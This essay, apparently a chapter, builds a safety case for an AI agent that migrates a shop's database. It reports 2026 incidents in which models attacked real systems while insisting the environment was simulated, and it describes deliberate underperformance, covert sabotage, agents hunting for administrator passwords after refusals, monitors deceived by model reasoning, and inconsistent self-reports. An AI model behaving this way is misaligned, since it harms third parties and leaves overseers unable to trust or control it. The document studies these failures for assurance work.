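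More realistic tests should make it harder for the model to tell that it is being evaluated. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and adds realistic infrastructure. The shop can do this fairly cheaply by replaying developers' old requests on a full copy of its database while simulated customers place orders. It can later compare the trials with live work. If the agent makes a mistake in 1 of 500 trial migrations but 1 of 100 live ones, evaluation awareness could be the reason, or the live migrations may be harder.

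Anthropic also plans to keep some arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. This seems wise, because nobody can show that a test is realistic enough when the model is better than its testers at telling tests from real use.

A model may also mistake live work for a simulation and behave worse than it would if it understood the consequences. This contributed to several incidents in 2026.

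### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the models had become highly focused on solving the test and had probed their surroundings for its solutions. Kumari notes that the company did not conclude that the models knew they were in a test.

Anthropic searched its test records and found four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as testers normally do for such exercises. It examined three of the incidents in depth in an alignment assessment published in September.

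Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet it was using was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model stopped when it discovered the mistake, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran that part of the incident.

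Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was not real. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to during the task.

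In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and the other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

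Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. The shop's agent has no such instructions, but it could still reason in the same biased way. Suppose its prompt says it is working in staging, but new orders from real customers keep arriving. A careful agent would stop and ask, but one with Mythos 5's tendencies might decide that the orders were part of a realistic simulation and go on deleting.

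The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5, in which the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain that case.

After the package incident, Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 about what it had done. The model sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have had real consequences, but its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answers. An operator therefore learns little by asking an agent whether it would ever delete live data without permission.

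Newer models behave better, but it is unclear by how much. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems.

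### Worse work without a warning

An agent can also do harm by working badly on purpose, as in the first of Anthropic's eight pathways. Anthropic accepts that such underperformance is hard to detect, but argues that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. However, one deliberately faulty migration could make the shop lose orders.

A model might work badly because it objects to the task. A developer might ask the shop's agent to purge old customer complaints, which could look like an attempt to destroy evidence. If the agent objects, the shop needs it to say so and stop. If it instead writes a faulty migration on purpose, the result looks like an ordinary mistake. The shop could test for this by giving the agent the same migration with different stated purposes and comparing the results. Each version needs repeated trials, because even a willing agent sometimes fails.

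Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe more active sabotage. In their high-stakes simulations, leading models working as agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The researchers built these scenarios to look for failures, so the results don't show how often such sabotage occurs in ordinary work.

### What training, interpretability and audits add

Training can make bad behaviour rarer. Anthropic found that biased reasoning generally decreased across its released models. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the company found no single root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, so it cannot show that it has removed the cause. In April 2026 Anthropic described another model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far, but noted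 that it sometimes took concerning actions. A model that behaves better on average can still have rare but serious lapses, and the shop's target is about rare events.

Training can also make the evidence less reliable. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. If training rewards the model for how that text looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this kind of grading pressure among the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, along with direct training on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. That case weakens the second step of Claim 5's argument, which requires many of a model's attempts to be monitored.

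Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle avoid the problem of silence, because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals through its behaviour. Anthropic used it to study the Mythos 5 incident. The analysis "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This helped to explain an incident the company already knew about, but it falls far short of showing that a model has no dangerous dispositions. The shop could not currently base a claim on interpretability.

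Alignment audits, in which testers put a model through many situations and look for misbehaviour, are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as in these incidents. The company had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain. In a later post, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, it wrote that the soundness of a safety claim depends on the evaluation behind it.

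The incidents also tested monitoring. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the auto mode reviewer would have blocked two of the three main incidents. This is a good reason to show a reviewer the agent's actions but not its explanations. The shop should also not count a second model's approval as strong evidence if that model has read the first one's reasons.

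### Carelessness and misalignment

The accidental deletions of 2025 and 2026 need no hidden motive to explain them. In the threat model for its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguishes models that persistently pursue dangerous goals, models that do so only in some situations, and models that make more innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. A database agent's case has to cover all of these, along with the recklessness that appeared in the cybersecurity tests. The evidence for each is different:

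| Cause of the damage | Example in the shop | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: the agent misunderstands the situation | It trusts an estimated row count and deletes the old orders table too early | Counts of mistakes in trials and live work |
| Recklessness: the agent sees a warning sign and continues | The database refuses a command, so the agent looks for an administrator's password | Replays in which engineers make the warning clearer |
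| A hidden aim: the agent works towards something other than its task | It weakens the audit log during an unrelated migration | The supplier's audits and the limits on the agent's access |

Researchers disagree about whether AI failures will more often be accidents or the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a paper presented at the ICLR conference in April 2026, Anthropic researchers measured how consistently models fail when they attempt the same problem many times. Failures became less consistent as tasks became harder, so the researchers expected failures resembling industrial accidents to be more common. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion that organisations should concentrate on accidents, because the method needs tasks with known correct answers and many failures in real organisations happen where nobody has defined one.

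The distinction matters because scattered mistakes are easier to catch than systematic ones. If the shop's agent plans the same migration twice and makes unrelated errors, comparing the plans will probably reveal them, but a systematic error is likely to appear in both. Kinne's objection applies to the shop too, since its migrations have a correct number of rows but often no correct answer about what the developer wanted.

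Engineers can sometimes tell carelessness from recklessness by replaying an incident, as Anthropic did. Suppose the shop's agent deleted a production volume and then wrote, like the agent at PocketOS, that it had expected to affect only staging. The engineers could restart the agent just before the deletion, on a copy of the system, and add a clear notice that the volume holds production data. If the agent now stops, it probably lacked information the first time, and better labels would help. If it usually deletes the volume anyway, better labels will not be enough. The engineers should run the replay many times, because the agent may stop by luck in a single run, as Anthropic's research model did.

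The shop can turn part of this into a testable claim. For example, it could claim that in at least 99% of cases where the database or the gate refuses a command, the agent reports the refusal and does not look for another route. Kaya and colleagues' small models sometimes failed in this way, by searching for an administrator's password. About 300 varied trials without a failure would support the claim, if the agent did not recognise them as trials.

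No number of such trials would support a claim that the agent has no hidden aim, because an agent with one might behave well until it had an opportunity worth taking. The shop could cite its supplier's risk report, but that report is about catastrophes and depends heavily on detection methods that METR doubts. It would be more honest for the safety case to list as an assumption that the model has no hidden aim to destroy or disclose records. The shop should then work out how much an agent with such an aim could destroy with the migration account before anyone noticed.

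## Combining the arguments and finding where they fail together

None of the shop's arguments meets the target by itself, because the agent makes mistakes, the gate misses some of them, and some restores fail. The shop loses records when all three failures happen on the same task, so the safety case has to establish how often that happens.

As a claim tree, the case looks like this (all the figures are illustrative):

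- Top claim: The agent causes a permanent loss of customer records no more than once in 20 years on average.
  - Claim 1: The agent proposes a harmful change in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Evidence: trial migrations and the record of live work.
  - Claim 2: The gate, including any reviewer, misses no more than 1 in 100 harmful changes. Evidence: tests with planted mistakes.
  - Claim 3: The shop fails to restore its records after no more than 1 in 100 harmful changes. Evidence: restore drills.
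  - Claim 4: The agent cannot bypass the gate or reach the backups. Evidence: the permissions in force and a search for stored passwords.
  - Assumption: The model has no hidden aim to destroy records.

A harmful change here is one that would destroy records the shop needs. At 73,000 tasks a year, the agent would propose 73 of them, so it is much more careless than the agent in the earlier examples, which wrongly destroyed records about three times a year. If the gate and the restores fail independently, the risk per task is:

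0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

That comes to about 0.007 losses a year, or one every 137 years. The target is 0.05 a year, so the shop seems to have a sevenfold margin.

### One fault that defeats both safeguards

The margin disappears if the gate and the restores tend to fail on the same changes. Suppose that a common cause, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, defeats both of them for 1% of harmful proposals. The risk per task is then:

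0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The shop would lose records about 0.7 times a year, or once every 16 months, which is nearly fifteen times the target. Independent failures add only 0.007 a year. A better gate would hardly help, because it would reduce only the independent failures.

Testing the two safeguards separately would not show whether they fail on the same changes. Suppose that in testing, the gate misses 1 in 100 harmful changes and 1 in 100 restores fail. Both safeguards would then fail on 1 in 10,000 harmful changes if the failures are unrelated, but on 1 in 100 if they always happen on the same changes.

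The shop therefore has to test the whole chain with harmful changes. With 73 harmful proposals a year, the target allows both safeguards to fail on about 1 in 1,460 of them. To show a rate that low by the rule of three, the shop would need to test about 4,400 varied harmful changes with no permanent loss. An automated test on copies of the database could run that many, but a copy may lack a fault that matters, such as a wrong setting in production.

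The shop can also look for common causes directly. These are some realistic ones:

| Common cause | Effect on the gate | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A settings file labels the live database "staging" | The gate allows any deletion | The backup program skips the database |
| An import gives recent orders old dates | The gate treats their retention period as over | The archive program deletes its copies for the same reason |
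| Every check counts rows and none compares values | The gate accepts a migration that changes order totals | Nobody notices until the correct backups have expired |
| The agent finds an administrator's password | The agent connects without passing the gate | The agent deletes the backups |
| An engineer rushes an urgent migration | The engineer switches the gate off | The engineer pauses the log archive to save time |

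Some of these shared dependencies are easy to remove. The backup program could get its list of databases from the cloud provider instead of the settings file, and backups in a separate cloud account would survive a stolen database password. Dependence on one person is harder to remove. In a small shop, the same administrator may approve the migrations, maintain the gate and run the restores, so one mistaken belief can affect all three.

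If one language model plans a migration, reviews it and writes the restore script, it may misread the developer's request the same way at each step. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out.

Safeguards can also fail together without any shared fault, because some tasks are hard for all of them. The agent's real mistakes will probably cluster around ambiguous requests, where a gate is also weakest. A gate that misses 1 in 100 planted mistakes might miss 1 in 10 of the agent's own, so the shop should test it on mistakes the agent has made.

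### A ledger for different kinds of evidence

The shop's evidence also varies in kind, and some of it cannot be added together. Huang proposes an assurance ledger to keep track. Each entry names a requirement, the deployment it applies to and the evidence that would be enough. The last of these is a contract, which takes one of three forms:

- Exact: the requirement holds in every run of the deployment, under stated assumptions.
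- Suite: the requirement applied at least a set number of times in a named collection of runs, and the agent never broke it.
- Risk: the probability of a violation is below a limit, with a stated confidence, for a stated mix of tasks.

The evidence has a type as well. It may be exact, a result on a suite, an upper or lower limit on a risk, or merely descriptive, like the share of failures that an alarm detected. A requirement is established if the evidence meets its contract. It is addressed but not established if the shop has a suitable method that has not yet produced enough evidence, and unaddressed if the shop has no such method. Part of the shop's ledger might look like this (the statuses are illustrative):

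| Requirement | Contract | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The migration tool never deletes an order before its recorded retention period ends | Exact | Established, but only for the deployment with the gate switched on |
| The agent reports a refused command in at least 99% of cases and looks for no other route | Risk | Addressed but not established, because engineers have finished 120 of 300 trials |
| The gate and the restores both fail on no more than 1 in 1,460 harmful changes | Risk | Unaddressed until the shop tests them together |
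| The model has no hidden aim to destroy records | Exact | Unaddressed, so the case lists it as an assumption |

Evidence about one deployment does not count for another, so the shop cannot use test results from the gated version to show that a migration bypassing the gate is safe.

Huang tried the ledger on the same 456 phone company runs as the gate, which consisted of 114 tasks attempted four times each. The agent used a Claude model from February 2025, so its error rates tell us little about current agents. Huang added the checking methods one at a time:

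| Method added | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score, based on the outcome | 231 |
| A program that compares each run with 19 of the company's rules | 391 |
| A check that the agent's own findings supported certain actions | 401 |
| An alarm trained to predict failure from the early part of a run | 407 |

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but they could still be unsafe because each method detects only one kind of failure.

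The alarm and the benchmark flagged 161 runs in common, compared with about 93 expected if they were independent, because the alarm had learned from the benchmark's scores. The alarm had also learned to miss violations that the benchmark misses, and it detected none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a phone line against the rules. Huang therefore counts two sources with the same labels as one. The rule checker and the benchmark flagged 178 runs in common, close to the 171 expected by chance, so the rule checker added much more new information than the alarm did.

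The ledger established fairly little. It covered the 19 rules in the table and a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs. Seven of these 20 rules met a suite contract, and the agent had broken each of the other 13 at least once. A gate then enforced one of those 13, the ban on restoring certain lines, which made it an exact guarantee. The ledger did not address how likely the agent was to break any of the rules in real use. Huang used simple stand-ins for several published methods and data from only one company, so the experiment is better evidence for the bookkeeping than for the accuracy of any method.

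The ledger also includes a rule for combining limits by adding them. If, for example, at most 2% of runs fail the benchmark and at most another 1% pass it but break a rule, then at most 3% break a rule. This holds whether or not the failures are related. The 2% limit alone would not limit violations, because the benchmark could pass any number of runs that break a rule.

### Contracts between layers

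*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes a way to combine safeguards at the design stage. Each layer has a contract consisting of an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, and each guarantee holds with some probability.

The paper's example is a care robot that has to visit three residents. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The second checks the surroundings and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot as it moves and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. The paper argues that no single check could do all three jobs, because the information each job needs becomes available at a different time.

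For a migration, the first layer could compare the plan with the developer's request. The second could confirm which database the agent is connected to and that a recent backup exists. The third could stop the migration if it locked a table for too long. Writing down the assumptions would help the shop even if it never calculated a probability. If the gate and the backup program both depend on the settings file naming the right database, and no layer guarantees that it does, the shop has found a common cause of failure.

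In the paper, a run counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. In its illustrative figures, the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. Their failure rates add up to 23%, so at least 77% of runs are safe, however the failures are related. If each layer makes the next more likely to succeed, the figure could be about 86%. Both figures fall far short of the shop's target of 7 losses in 10 million tasks. To meet that target when a safe run needs all three layers to work, each layer could fail only about twice in 10 million tasks, and no feasible test could show a failure rate that low.

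The shop can reach its target only with safeguards that back each other up, so that the records survive if either the gate or the restore works. But how the failures are related matters much more in this arrangement. If the shop knows only that each safeguard fails 1 time in 100, both could still fail together as often as 1 time in 100, as in the common cause example. Layered contracts help organise the case, but they do not provide evidence about joint failures.

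The paper's sharper lower limit on safety also needs correcting. The formula adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together but leaves out the case in which all three fail, so its result can be higher than the true figure. In the paper's own example it gives 83.0%, while the exact figure from the same inputs is 82.6%. The simpler sum, which does not add back the pairs, is a valid lower limit.

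The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is also less convincing for databases than for robots, because it relies partly on physical actions being hard to reverse. The shop can run a migration on a copy first and undo many changes afterwards.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Calculations like these assume that the evidence means what the shop thinks it means. Defeaters are doubts about exactly that, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types. Suppose the shop claims that no more than 1 in 100 restores fail, and cites 300 successful drills:

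- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim: last month, engineers failed to restore 3 of 20 damaged tables.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the program that checks the drills reports success even when the restored table is empty.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim: every drill restored a deleted table, but the agent's real mistakes mostly alter values.

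Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a formal stage. The developer first builds a positive case, in which every step must follow logically from the claims below it and any stated conditions. People then look for defeaters and try to resolve each one. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts, assesses the risk from each and decides whether to accept it.

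Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. If the shop could not answer the doubt about empty tables, its top claim would be unsupported even with an excellent gate. This rule is strict but sensible, because a faulty checking program makes the "1 in 100" figure meaningless, and multiplying that figure by other numbers cannot fix it.

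Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a published template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sketches an argument that a model lacks the ability to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The template relies on tests of the model's hacking skills to address familiar attacks, and on the developer to address new kinds by monitoring events, revising the safety case and, if necessary, withdrawing the model.

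The reviewers expanded the part about new attacks into an argument with seven components. In this argument, the developer would detect an attack within one day, revise the case within five and take the model offline within one more. The reviewers invented confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% for those three steps, and others for the conditions attached to them. From these they calculated about 20% confidence that the developer would finish within a week. To be 95% confident, they would have needed 99.3% confidence in every component. They doubted that anyone could justify that figure, especially for a prediction about what executives would do. Goemans and colleagues had listed the commercial incentive against a shutdown as a defeater.

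The calculation treated the components as independent, but Barrett and colleagues noted that the same team and budget might serve all three steps. They also asked 50 copies of a small language model, each playing a different expert, how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold up. Seven of the answers fell between 62% and 73%. Barrett and colleagues valued this consistency, and their method had done well on 100 forecasting questions. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

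Specialists generally distrust such confidence figures. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed calculation would give trustworthy results in practice. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed these methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Even Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers mainly for comparisons. One reason is that every extra claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one.

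The shop should therefore distinguish failure rates from degrees of belief. It can measure how often restores fail by running drills, but it has no similar way to measure how likely it is that its list of hazards is complete, so a figure such as 90% would mostly be an opinion.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that to cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. According to the company's tests, the model lacked at least one of these.

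*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a review of the case by six outside reviewers using Assurance 2.0. Each worked about one day a week for three months. Some of the gaps they found were basic. The case did not define severe harm or specify whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

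The most relevant finding for production systems is that an AI may not need stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would have to be exceptionally good at hiding. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because ordinary controls let a single bad change through.

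An AI that wanted to do harm could make the same kind of change that CrowdStrike and Knight Capital made, so those incidents are relevant to DeepMind's case even if it was about deliberate harm. DeepMind's controls may be better than those companies' controls, but the published case did not describe them in enough detail for anyone to judge.

The reviewers considered the test results moderately good evidence that the model performed poorly on the tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against accepting the safety case. The first concerns the safety case's use of test results, the second its reliance on human oversight, and the third its lack of evidence about how the company develops and manages its systems.

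The reviewers called DeepMind's safety case unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case for a real decision or intended it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. DeepMind made the review possible by publishing the case.

The review took about four months of one person's time, which is too much for a small shop. But a colleague from another team could write a counter-case in an afternoon. The colleague might argue that the shop will lose records within two years, because an engineer will switch off the gate and pause the log archive during an urgent migration. The shop's engineers would need evidence that nobody can do both at once to rebut this.

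### Cases written to confirm that a system is safe

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

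The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the case set out to document the aircraft's safety, so they did not look hard for reasons to doubt it.

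A company whose agent has worked for a year without an incident could easily make the same mistake. A clean year would be weak evidence that the shop's agent was safe, but everyone who worked there would have got used to assuming it was.

Haddon-Cave wrote that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He proposed calling safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to danger, but the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) was still warning of "paper safety", in which documents take the place of real precautions.

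Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies STPA, argues more generally that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely her criticisms match Haddon-Cave's. Suppose the shop's administrator has to prove that restores work. One drill in ten fails, the administrator blames a network fault, and the repeat succeeds. The safety case then reports ten successful drills. The administrator has not lied, but an engineer trying to prove that restores do *not* work would have investigated the failure.

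Defenders of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Peter Ladkin was more sceptical, asking in a mailing-list discussion of *The Next Accident Awaits* (Ladkin, 2014) why assessors in civil aviation do not suffer badly from the same bias if it is such a big problem. It is a reasonable question, but a bias that everyone shares would be hard to notice from inside the profession. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

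Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case followed her advice. The 2025 review of the cyber template compares this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence partly cancel out. It cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. But an outside reviewer is not enough, since the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser. The reviewer has to want to find problems and must not rely on the same assumptions as the case's authors.

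### The 2026 critique of AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most safety cases for advanced AI don't follow enough of the safety engineering method they are named after. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI developers tend to test a finished model and then use the results to argue that they can release it. The paper compares this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during testing, when its safety comes mainly from decisions engineers made much earlier.

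They also criticize individual arguments. In the cyber template, the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. The 2025 reviewers had to expand this same claim before they could assess it.

Goemans and colleagues have a partial answer, since they deliberately limited their argument to deployment decisions, acknowledged that earlier decisions matter too, and presented the template as a proof of concept. The alternative from Feakins and colleagues is also only a sketch. It covers two hazardous events and draws its evidence from existing research, so it does not yet show that the traditional method would make an advanced model any safer.

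Some AI safety researchers doubt the value of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing once it had a single convincing case. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading of the British defence rules, under which evaluation continues until the equipment goes out of service. Both replies apply to safety cases written as engineers should write them, and a company with a release date may not write them that way.

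The shop cannot influence how its supplier trained the model, so part of this critique is beyond its control. But it designs the permissions, the gate and the backups, and most of the argument depends on these. If it wrote the case in the week before launch, its engineers would probably describe whatever permissions the agent already had and look for reasons why they were acceptable. They should start writing the case before anyone creates the agent's account, when it still takes almost no work to split that account in two or to put the backups under someone else's control.

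## Keeping the case valid when the model or the system changes

The shop's safety case describes the deployment as it stands on launch day, and parts of that description will soon be wrong. A pressure valve that passes a test in March is much the same valve in June, apart from wear that engineers can predict. An agent can change overnight without anyone at the shop touching it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for what follows: a system no longer merits a claim it once merited, although it never failed a release test. For the shop's agent, there are at least five causes:

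- The supplier updates the model, sometimes under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).
- Engineers edit the prompt or replace a tool.
- Permissions spread. Someone gives the migration account access to the payments table for one urgent job and forgets to remove it.
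- The agent alters the system it works on. A correct migration can rename a table that one of the gate's rules mentions.
- Other agents come to depend on its work. If a stock-ordering agent starts to read the archive tables, deleting one of them can stop deliveries.

An agent that keeps notes between sessions also changes itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends saving checkpoints of an agent's memory, so operators can return the agent to an earlier state.

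### What each piece of evidence depends on

The shop needs to know which claims a change affects. Otherwise it must either repeat every test or rely on results that may no longer apply. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that ties each piece of evidence to a claim. Each entry records a review date, the components the evidence depends on, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions and controls behind it.

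Each piece of evidence has a critical, relevant or peripheral dependency on a component. A major change to the component invalidates the evidence if the dependency is critical. If the dependency is relevant, the shop repeats the test, and if it is peripheral, a person checks that the evidence still holds. Smaller changes have milder effects. When evidence becomes invalid, its claim goes back to "unresolved", and whoever authorised the deployment must review that decision.

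Suppose a developer asks the agent to split the orders table into current and past orders. The migration is correct, but the gate's rule on retention periods still names the old table. The tests of the gate depend critically on the table layout, so the register marks both the claim about the gate and the top claim as unsupported. The agent should not run another migration until engineers have updated the rule and repeated the tests.

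This works only if the engineers have declared the right dependencies. In Srivastava's invented example, a major model change invalidates the tests of a server-side check that rejects oversized refunds. That seems too strict, because the testers forced the oversized requests and the check works whatever the model writes. Omitting a dependency is more dangerous than declaring an unnecessary one. Srivastava requires a retest of any entry with no declared dependencies after a change bigger than a patch, but this rule does not help with an entry that lists three dependencies and omits a fourth.

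The register also has no rule for small changes that add up. Ten edits to the prompt might each count as a harmless patch but together give the agent quite different instructions. The shop could treat the prompt as new after, say, every five edits. Srivastava acknowledges this gap. Nobody has yet tested the register on a real system.

### A model upgrade at the shop

Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire the shop's model in two months. The prompt, tools, permissions and backups stay the same. The four claims from the shop's claim tree fare very differently:

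| Evidence | What it supports | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Trial migrations and the record of live work | Claim 1: the agent rarely proposes a harmful change | Invalid, so the shop needs new trials |
| Tests of the gate's fixed rules | Claim 2: the gate rarely misses a harmful change | Valid, if the gate rejects every statement it cannot interpret |
| Error rates of the automated reviewer | Claim 2 | Retest, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to recognise |
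| Restore drills | Claim 3: restores rarely fail | Valid for the files and the procedure, but someone should check that the drills cover the new model's kinds of damage |
| Permissions in force and the search for passwords | Claim 4: the agent cannot bypass the gate or reach the backups | Valid |
| Joint tests of the gate and the restores | Top claim | Retest with the new model's mistakes added |
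| The supplier's risk report | Assumption that the model has no hidden aim | Replace with the report on the new model |

The shop can re-establish claim 1 with relatively few trials. The claim allows 73 harmful proposals a year, or one per 20 migrations if they can arise only in the year's 1,460 migrations. By the rule of three, about 60 trials with no harmful proposals would support it. The new model will probably make some, so the shop should plan for more trials. With 300, it could observe up to eight harmful proposals and still support the claim.

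Claim 2 is harder. To show that the gate and the reviewer together miss no more than 1 in 100 harmful changes, the shop has to test them on about 300 harmful changes and catch every one. If the new model proposes a harmful change in 2% of trials, 300 trials will produce only about six. Engineers would have to plant the rest, and planted changes may be easier to spot than the model's own.

The shop cannot skip these trials just because the new model is better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates within families of small open-weight models. On one set of programming problems, each old version solved between 121 and 296, and its replacement failed 17 to 40 of those. No single signal reliably predicted which problems the new version would fail. Larger models may regress less often, but the shop would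 still have to find out which of its tasks the new model fails.

A safety case also cannot assume that the same instructions will have the same effect on a new model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models identical rules, memories and role descriptions, then put them under pressure to break workplace rules. In 5,760 runs, every model first promised strong compliance. With the full instructions, one model then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs and another in 6.2%, so replacing the first with the second would roughly double the violations. The third model did not differ significantly from the second. The test used multiple-choice questions and models from different companies, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in an ordinary upgrade. It does show that asking a new model whether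 it will follow the rules is not a useful test.

An upgrade can look safer in one test and less safe in another. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. But in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The tests covered different situations, so both results may be right, but neither can replace tests on the shop's own migrations.

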